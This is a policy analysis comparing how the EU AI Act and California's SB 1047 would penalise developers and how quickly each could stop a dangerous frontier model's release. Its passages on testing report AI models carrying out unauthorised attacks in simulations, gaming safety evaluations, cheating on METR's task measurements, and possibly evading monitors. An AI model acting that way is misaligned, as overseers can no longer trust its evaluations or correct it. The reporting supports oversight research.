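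The loss of early penalties was a real concession, because a developer that ignored its own protocol for a year would have faced no civil penalty if it hadn't hurt anyone or created an imminent threat. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* supported the final bill but called it "rather scary" to impose serious fines only after large harms.

The Attorney General could also have sought a penalty for a violation that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The bill didn't define "imminent risk or threat", so the developer in the power-grid example could have disputed that there was one. It could have argued before launch that nobody outside the company had access to the model, and after launch that nobody had yet tried to attack anything. A judge might well have rejected both arguments, particularly if the company had announced a launch date, but the Attorney General couldn't have counted on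 that.

Under the final text, bodily harm, harm to property or theft was enough to trigger a penalty, even if it fell short of critical harm. If a developer had violated its protocol and its model had then caused even modest damage to another company's servers, the Attorney General could have sought the full 10 per cent.

### The same company under both laws

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion and has spent $400 million on computing power to train its latest model. The EU's maximum fine would be 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million. California's maximum would have been $40 million for a first violation and $120 million for a later one.

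| Violation | EU maximum fine | SB 1047 maximum penalty (from the bill's text) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor safety testing, with no harm or imminent threat | $600 million | None |
| First violation that causes harm or poses an imminent threat | $600 million | $40 million |
| Later violation that causes harm or poses an imminent threat | $600 million | $120 million |

California's maximum penalty for a first violation would have matched the EU's only if training had cost 30 per cent of the company's turnover, or $6 billion for a company with turnover of $20 billion. For later violations, training would have had to cost 10 per cent of turnover, or $2 billion.

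A younger company could have faced larger penalties in California than in the EU. If the same developer had trained the same model when its turnover was $200 million, 3 per cent would have been $6 million, so the EU's €15 million alternative would have applied. California's maximum penalties would still have been $40 million and $120 million. The EU's formula depends on a company's turnover and California's on its training spending, which is often the better guide to how dangerous its models could be.

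After a disaster, damages would have made a developer's potential liability greater under SB 1047 than under the AI Act. If the model had helped to cause a $2 billion blackout, the Attorney General could have sought the penalty plus damages, which the bill did not cap. The AI Act doesn't let the Commission recover damages, so European victims would have to sue under other laws.

### Whether liability would have made developers careful

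Supporters of SB 1047 expected the prospect of a lawsuit to make developers examine their own models, without the Attorney General having to examine every one. thezvi argued that companies already have to take reasonable care not to hurt others, and that a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe would face ruinous lawsuits under existing law. SB 1047 would have required developers to write and publish safety plans, so that outsiders could criticise the plans in advance and a court could later judge whether a developer had followed its plan.

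Relying on liability has advantages. Developers know far more about their models than any official does, and SB 1047 would have let them choose their own precautions. Officials would not have had to decide in advance which tests were good enough. Liability also applies to every company all the time, while the AI Office has to choose a few models to examine.

But a company that thinks only about money will compare the expected cost of a disaster with the cost of preventing it. Suppose the developer with $20 billion in turnover thinks that skipping another month of safety tests would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $2 billion blackout. The expected cost of damages and a first penalty is about $2 million. If the new model would raise turnover by 5 per cent, a month's delay would cost about $83 million in sales, so liability gives the company very little reason to wait.

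A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's worth. If a company is worth $300 billion, a harm of $3 trillion costs its shareholders no more than a harm of $300 billion. Liability therefore deters least where the potential harm is greatest, and it can't deter anyone from a disaster that would leave no courts to sue in. Requiring developers to carry insurance would help with moderate disasters, but SB 1047 didn't require it.

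The threat of liability is also weaker if victims can't prove that a particular model contributed to the harm. An attacker might have used several models, or found the same information elsewhere. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make their models' actions traceable to them. It would also have voided contracts that shifted liability to customers, and let courts disregard corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid paying.

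Supporters' strongest reply is that the bill didn't rely on liability alone. Audits, whistleblowers and injunctions could all have helped prevent harm, and a company's managers care about their reputations and their neighbours as well as its share price. This is a reasonable defence of the whole bill, but it implies that someone in the state government would sometimes have had to assess a danger in advance, which again raises the question of who was qualified to do so.

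### How the Attorney General has acted since

SB 53 should be the best guide to how California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would have enforced SB 1047, but there is little evidence so far. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards promised in its safety framework. OpenAI denied the allegation. The Attorney General does not appear to have sued any developer under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months.

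This might reflect caution, a lack of specialists or a lack of strong cases. The office may also be investigating in private. A $1 million penalty is small next to the cost of fighting a company like OpenAI in court, so the office might have been more willing to use a law with penalties forty times as large.

Bonta and the Commission can both react to a public scandal involving AI within weeks, using other laws. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were generating sexual images of real people without their consent. Bonta announced an investigation and, two days later, sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. The Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok under the Digital Services Act that same month, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

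Anyone could see Grok's images and recognise the harm, but a dangerous capability in an unreleased model is much harder to notice. A letter like Bonta's also has no legal force of its own, so a company doesn't have to comply until a court agrees with the Attorney General.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's review of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is closer to the work SB 1047 would have required of his office. Bonta had power over the plan because OpenAI began as a charity, and he used that power to negotiate commitments on safety and governance before letting the company go ahead. This suggests that his office can bargain with a frontier developer over a technical subject when the company needs something from it. SB 1047 would have given the office less leverage, since developers wouldn't have needed its approval to release a model.

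### Political pressure

The Commission supervises American AI companies and also negotiates trade with the American government on behalf of the EU, which is an awkward combination. The commissioners responsible for trade and industry will have views on any decision to withdraw a model.

The United States has shown it is willing to retaliate against EU enforcement. After the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral AI, SAP and Spotify among the possible targets. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. A decision to withdraw a leading American model from the EU would be a much bigger provocation than the fine.

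These threats haven't stopped the Commission from fining American companies, including Google, which it fined €890 million. The Commission also faces pressure to enforce the rules. Wilson Sonsini notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights have called for strong enforcement of AI rules, and von der Leyen could hardly ask for slower development while ignoring a model her own staff thought dangerous. Trade threats are therefore more likely to affect which measure the Commission chooses than whether it acts. Binding commitments would appeal to both sides, since the Commission could present them as a success and the company could say that nobody had found it guilty.

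California's Attorney General does not have to worry about tariffs. Voters elect the Attorney General separately, so Governor Newsom couldn't have dismissed one for suing a developer. Suing a large technology company can also be popular. But frontier developers are major employers and taxpayers in the state, and they can spend heavily on elections. Several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed SB 1047, so an Attorney General seeking higher office might have hesitated to enforce it.

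The federal government would have been the greater threat to SB 1047. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 1047 would have been an obvious target because it was stricter than SB 53 and could have blocked a release nationwide. The bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have disabled it with a single clause. Even an unsuccessful federal lawsuit could have weakened enforcement, because a judge might have suspended the law while the case continued, and the few state lawyers who understood frontier AI would have spent that time defending SB 1047 instead of enforcing it.

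## How long each route would take

Legal powers can only prevent a dangerous release if officials use them in time. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 42. On day 10 the developer discovers in testing that the model can break into the networks that run a power grid, but nobody outside the company knows. Until launch, staff use the model only for testing.

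The EU could try to stop the release after an alert from the scientific panel, or after reading the developer's model report. California could have gone to court under SB 1047 after reading the safety and security protocol, or after an annual audit. The timelines below are in calendar days, and they rely on assumptions for many of the steps because no enforcer has completed any of these routes.

### Release dates and testing times

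The six weeks are an estimate, because developers rarely announce when they finish training a model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before OpenAI released it. An AI model researched that collection of public information, and miclchen spot-checked it. METR's estimate that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones suggests a longer gap, and six weeks is roughly in the middle. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for six months, but it had fewer serious competitors then.

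*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) found that the major companies together released a flagship model every 38 days in 2023, every 14 days in 2025 and every 8 days in 2026. At the 2026 rate, about five other flagship models would come out during the six weeks. A single company releases them less often. Anthropic left 73 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and another 70 before Opus 4.7. *Multi-Model Month* (Wondrasek) dates the Opus 4.7 release to 16 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later. With competitors releasing models this often, a developer will resist even a short delay.

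Outside testers usually get much less than six weeks. These are some of the periods that miclchen lists:

| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
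| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing appropriate for most systemic risks. None of these testers had that long. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that with more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again. Without that time, they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

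Starting earlier doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may still be changing. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that the UK institute first reviewed differed substantially in ability from the final one.

### The EU alert route

| Step | Best case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel gets evidence of the danger | Day 14 | Day 67 | Best case assumed; slow case observed |
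| Panel drafts an alert and 31 members approve it | 3 days (day 17) | 21 days (day 88) | Majority fixed by law; days assumed |
| AI Office processes the alert | 1 day (day 18) | 34 days (day 122) | Two-week limit fixed by law; delay for a question assumed |
| Commission consults the AI Board and demands access | 2 days (day 20) | 14 days (day 136) | Steps fixed by law; days assumed |
| Developer gives access | 3 days (day 23) | 14 days (day 150) | Assumed |
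| Evaluators test the model | 5 days (day 28) | 28 days (day 178) | Best case observed; slow case from the Code |
| Commission orders the developer to hold the model back | 3 days (day 31) | 28 days (day 206) | Assumed |

In the best case, an employee leaks the test results to a panel member on day 14, and the Commission acts 11 days before launch. In the slow case, the panel learns of the danger from published research. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September and found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It published the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September, 25 days after the release. With a similar delay here, the panel would get the evidence on day 67.

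Getting the evidence accounts for 53 days of the difference between the two cases, more than any other step, and the AI Office can do little to speed it up. Once the panel has evidence, even the fastest procedure takes 17 days, so a leak after day 25 would come too late.

An early leak wouldn't guarantee success either. The best case has only 11 days to spare, and a single slow step could use them up. A test of the length the Code recommends would fit only if the panel had its evidence by day 2, before the developer had discovered the danger. The Office would have to settle for a short test, which might be enough to show that the model can attack a network, but not to rule out other dangers.

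Officials can control some of the delays. The European Commission can set the deadline for access, and the provider must comply "without undue delay". Under the Commission's rules for the panel, the panel's secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on any measures that follow an alert. Appointing the members who drafted the alert would save time, since they would already know the case.

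This timeline also assumes the Commission is right that the AI Act applies before release. If it's wrong, the Office could prepare its demand for access but would have to wait until day 42 to send it. If access, testing and an order then moved at the same fast pace, the model would stay on the market until day 53.

### The EU report route

The Commission could act faster if the developer's own report revealed the danger, because it could order interim measures without testing the model.

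| Step | Best case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office receives the full model report | Day 42 | Day 63 | Fixed by the Code, for signatories |
| Officials read it and recognise the danger | 2 days (day 44) | 14 days (day 77) | Assumed |
| Model comes off the EU market | 2 days (day 46) | 112 days (day 189) | Observed under other EU laws |

The two days in the best case are based on the Commission's action over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. On 22 April 2024, the Commission threatened to suspend the rewards in the EU under the Digital Services Act and gave TikTok two days to object. TikTok suspended the rewards itself on 24 April. The Commission had asked for the company's risk assessment only a week earlier, so it can move quickly when it is worried about a product.

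The slow estimate comes from competition law. The Commission sent the chipmaker Broadcom its objections on 26 June 2019 and ordered interim measures on 16 October, 112 days later. It would presumably act faster on an imminent threat to a power grid than it did on Broadcom's contracts with its customers. But the Commission has never used its interim powers under the AI Act, and its lawyers would know that the first order was likely to be challenged in court. A challenge wouldn't automatically suspend the order, though the company could ask the EU's General Court to suspend it.

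Even in the best case, enforcement would come four days after release, because the full report isn't due until release day. That would be too late if the developer had published the weights.

How soon the Commission can act therefore depends mainly on when the report arrives. If the developer sent it a week early and officials worked at the same pace, the Commission could act on day 39. Doubling the staff who read reports would save a day or two, but an earlier deadline could save weeks.

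### The California lawsuit route

Under the final text of SB 1047, the Attorney General would have received the redacted protocol before training began, but the protocol couldn't have contained any test results.

| Step | Best case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General learns of the danger | Day 14 | Day 72 | Tip assumed; statement deadline fixed by the bill |
| Staff compare the facts with the full protocol | 3 days (day 17) | 14 days (day 86) | Assumed |
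| Office hires experts and gets their sworn statements | 7 days (day 24) | 42 days (day 128) | Assumed |
| Office sues and a judge orders the developer to hold the model back | 3 days (day 27) | 97 days (day 225) | Observed in other cases |

In the best case, an employee tells the Attorney General on day 14 that the developer is ignoring the safeguards in its own protocol. In the slow case, nobody reports this, and the Attorney General learns of the danger from the statement of compliance, which is due 30 days after release.

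SB 1047 set no deadlines for the courts, so the length of the last step has to be estimated from other lawsuits. California sued President Trump on 9 June 2025 over his deployment of the National Guard in Los Angeles, and a federal judge granted a temporary restraining order three days later. The slow estimate comes from the state's lawsuit against Uber and Lyft over their drivers' employment status, filed on 5 May 2020. California won a preliminary injunction on 10 August, 97 days later, but it didn't ask for the injunction until late June, so the court took about seven weeks to grant it.

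Neither case required the judge to understand a new technology before ruling. An AI developer could file hundreds of pages of test results overnight and argue that three days wasn't long enough to read them.

The outcome depends on whether the judge grants a restraining order. If the judge insisted on an ordinary motion for an injunction, California's rules would normally require 16 court days' notice. The earliest hearing for a lawsuit filed on day 24 would then be on day 46, four days after launch.

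A restraining order is also temporary. If the judge issued one on day 27 without notice to the developer, state law would require a further hearing within 15 days, or within 22 days if there was good cause. The Attorney General would have to win again by day 42 or day 49, probably against much better-prepared opponents.

An appeals court might pause an order won in the trial court. Appeals courts paused both the National Guard order and the Uber injunction before they took effect. A developer would have a weaker case for a pause in one respect, because judges could let it release its model later but couldn't undo a release. An appeal also wouldn't automatically pause an order against releasing a model, because California law automatically suspends orders to do something but not orders to refrain from doing it.

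### The California audit route

In the best case, an auditor is already working on the yearly audit and notices on day 14 that the developer has ignored its protocol. The auditor takes two weeks to finish the report, and the developer sends it on day 29. If the Attorney General needs a week to prepare and a judge acts in three days, the order arrives on day 39, three days before launch. All of these intervals except the court's three days are assumptions.

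This case requires a very cooperative developer. The bill gave no deadline for sending the report to the Attorney General, and it didn't require the auditor to warn anyone sooner. A developer could have received the report on day 28 and spent two weeks deciding what to redact.

In the slow case, the previous audit ends just before the model finishes training, and the next begins a year later. If that next audit takes eleven weeks, as long as METR's assessment of Anthropic, the auditor finishes on day 442. By then, a company releasing flagship models at Anthropic's recent pace would have launched five or six more. A month for redactions, eight weeks for the Attorney General to prepare and 97 days in court bring the total to 625 days.

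The result depends on the date of the audit. If audits are spread randomly over the year, about one in nine would end in a given six-week period, and a report in the last ten days of that period would leave too little time for even a fast lawsuit.

### The four routes together

| Route | Best case | Slow case | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU alert | Day 31, 11 days before launch | Day 206 | When the panel gets evidence |
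| EU model report | Day 46, 4 days after launch | Day 189 | When the report arrives |
| California lawsuit | Day 27, 15 days before launch | Day 225 | Whether a judge grants a restraining order |
| California audit | Day 39, 3 days before launch | Day 625 | When the audit takes place |

California's four-day lead over the EU alert route means very little, because it depends on guesses about how quickly a state office without AI specialists could find experts. The Attorney General would also be acting on documents and testimony, whereas the Commission would have tested the model itself.

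The results depend on the launch date. If the developer waited four weeks, as OpenAI may have with GPT-5, the lawsuit would succeed with one day to spare and the alert and audit routes would fail. With eight weeks, all three would have more than two weeks to spare. The report route would still miss the launch by four days, because delaying the release also delays the report.

The Commission could gain time if the developer launched elsewhere first. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 releases by four American companies, notes that developers have sometimes released models later in Europe or not at all. If this model launched in the United States on day 42 and in Europe on day 63, panel members who learned of the danger from the American launch could get an order by day 59, before the European launch. The order would cover only the European market.

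### Cooperative and secretive developers

A cooperative developer could make most of these steps unnecessary. Young (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* that OpenAI held the model back in September. If a company is willing to do this, a phone call from Brussels or Sacramento might achieve in a day as much as a formal order would.

The US government has already influenced a launch this way. mtslive reports in *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, by Callahan, reports that the government cleared the model under a voluntary framework on 26 June and that it went live on 9 July. A 13-day delay would be enough for the EU report route to work, provided the developer kept to its original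 date for the report.

But officials can't count on companies to cooperate. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might stop giving new models to the UK institute, and that Anthropic had, for the second time in a month, declined to submit one.

The timelines change much more if the developer hides the danger. Unless somebody leaks the results, the EU panel would have to find the danger after launch, which puts the earliest order at day 59. The report route might fail completely, since officials could read a misleading report in two days and find nothing wrong. In California, the compliance statement would be equally unreliable. An employee's tip could still lead to a court order on day 27, so the bill's whistleblower protection would matter most when a developer was hiding something. An auditor might also notice a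 missing test, though probably not a well-forged result.

Sometimes the developer may not know the truth either. METR (2026) tried to measure the longest software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust, but it concluded from other evidence that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

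More testing time might not have solved this. METR argued that checking whether future models have simply become better at evading monitors would need deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers don't normally get before a launch. OpenAI could also legally block METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but a less accommodating company could have delayed a warning until well after the model's release.

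### A model that never leaves the company

If the developer never releases the model but lets its engineers use it for ordinary work from day 14, the danger begins that day, and there is no launch to prevent.

SB 1047 would have required a compliance statement by day 44. If the statement was honest and the Attorney General and the court moved as quickly as in the best case, an order could have followed on day 57. A tip on day 14 would again have led to an order by day 27. In both cases, the engineers would already have been using the model for weeks.

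The EU route depends on whether internal use counts as placing the model on the market, as Pistillo argues it often does. If it does, the report would be due on day 14 and the Commission could, in theory, act by day 18. But its order would apply only in the EU, so engineers in San Francisco could carry on. If internal use doesn't count, the developer would have no reporting deadline, and the Commission would have little legal basis to act on an alert.

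### What a waiting period would change

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that would include a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors. According to the passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

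The proposed wait would not delay public release, so the developer in the example could still launch on day 42 and the dates for all four routes would not change. Engineers could also use the model for other work during the wait.

The proposal would help with one kind of internal use, which is having a model work on its successor. If the 60 days began when training ended, the best cases for the alert, lawsuit and audit routes would produce an order before that work could start. The lawsuit based on an honest compliance statement would too, with three days to spare. But none of the slow cases would finish even within 90 days.

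Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and may lengthen it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is too short for any of the formal routes here, but it would give the company's staff and outside evaluators some time to find a problem, and Anthropic could then extend the wait itself.

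The effect on the overall pace of AI would also be modest. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates depend on the same very uncertain forecasting model, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

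If a legislature extended the wait before public release, some routes would benefit much more than others. With a 60-day wait, the EU alert route could include the full four weeks of testing and still produce an order on day 54. In California, a judge could hear an ordinary motion for an injunction on day 46 without having to grant an emergency order first. The chance that an annual audit ended before launch would rise from about one in nine to one in six, or one in four with a 90-day wait. But even with a tip on day 14, a lawsuit as slow as the one against Uber and Lyft would still take until day 121.

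A longer wait before release would not by itself help the EU report route. The report would be due on day 60 or day 90, and the Commission would still be four days late. To fix this, the EU would have to count the deadline from the end of training instead of from the release. If the report were due on day 14, the Commission could act by day 18, before a launch planned for day 42.

Amodei's outline would similarly require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. It would also let the US government block commercial releases and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes about how to use it, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature.
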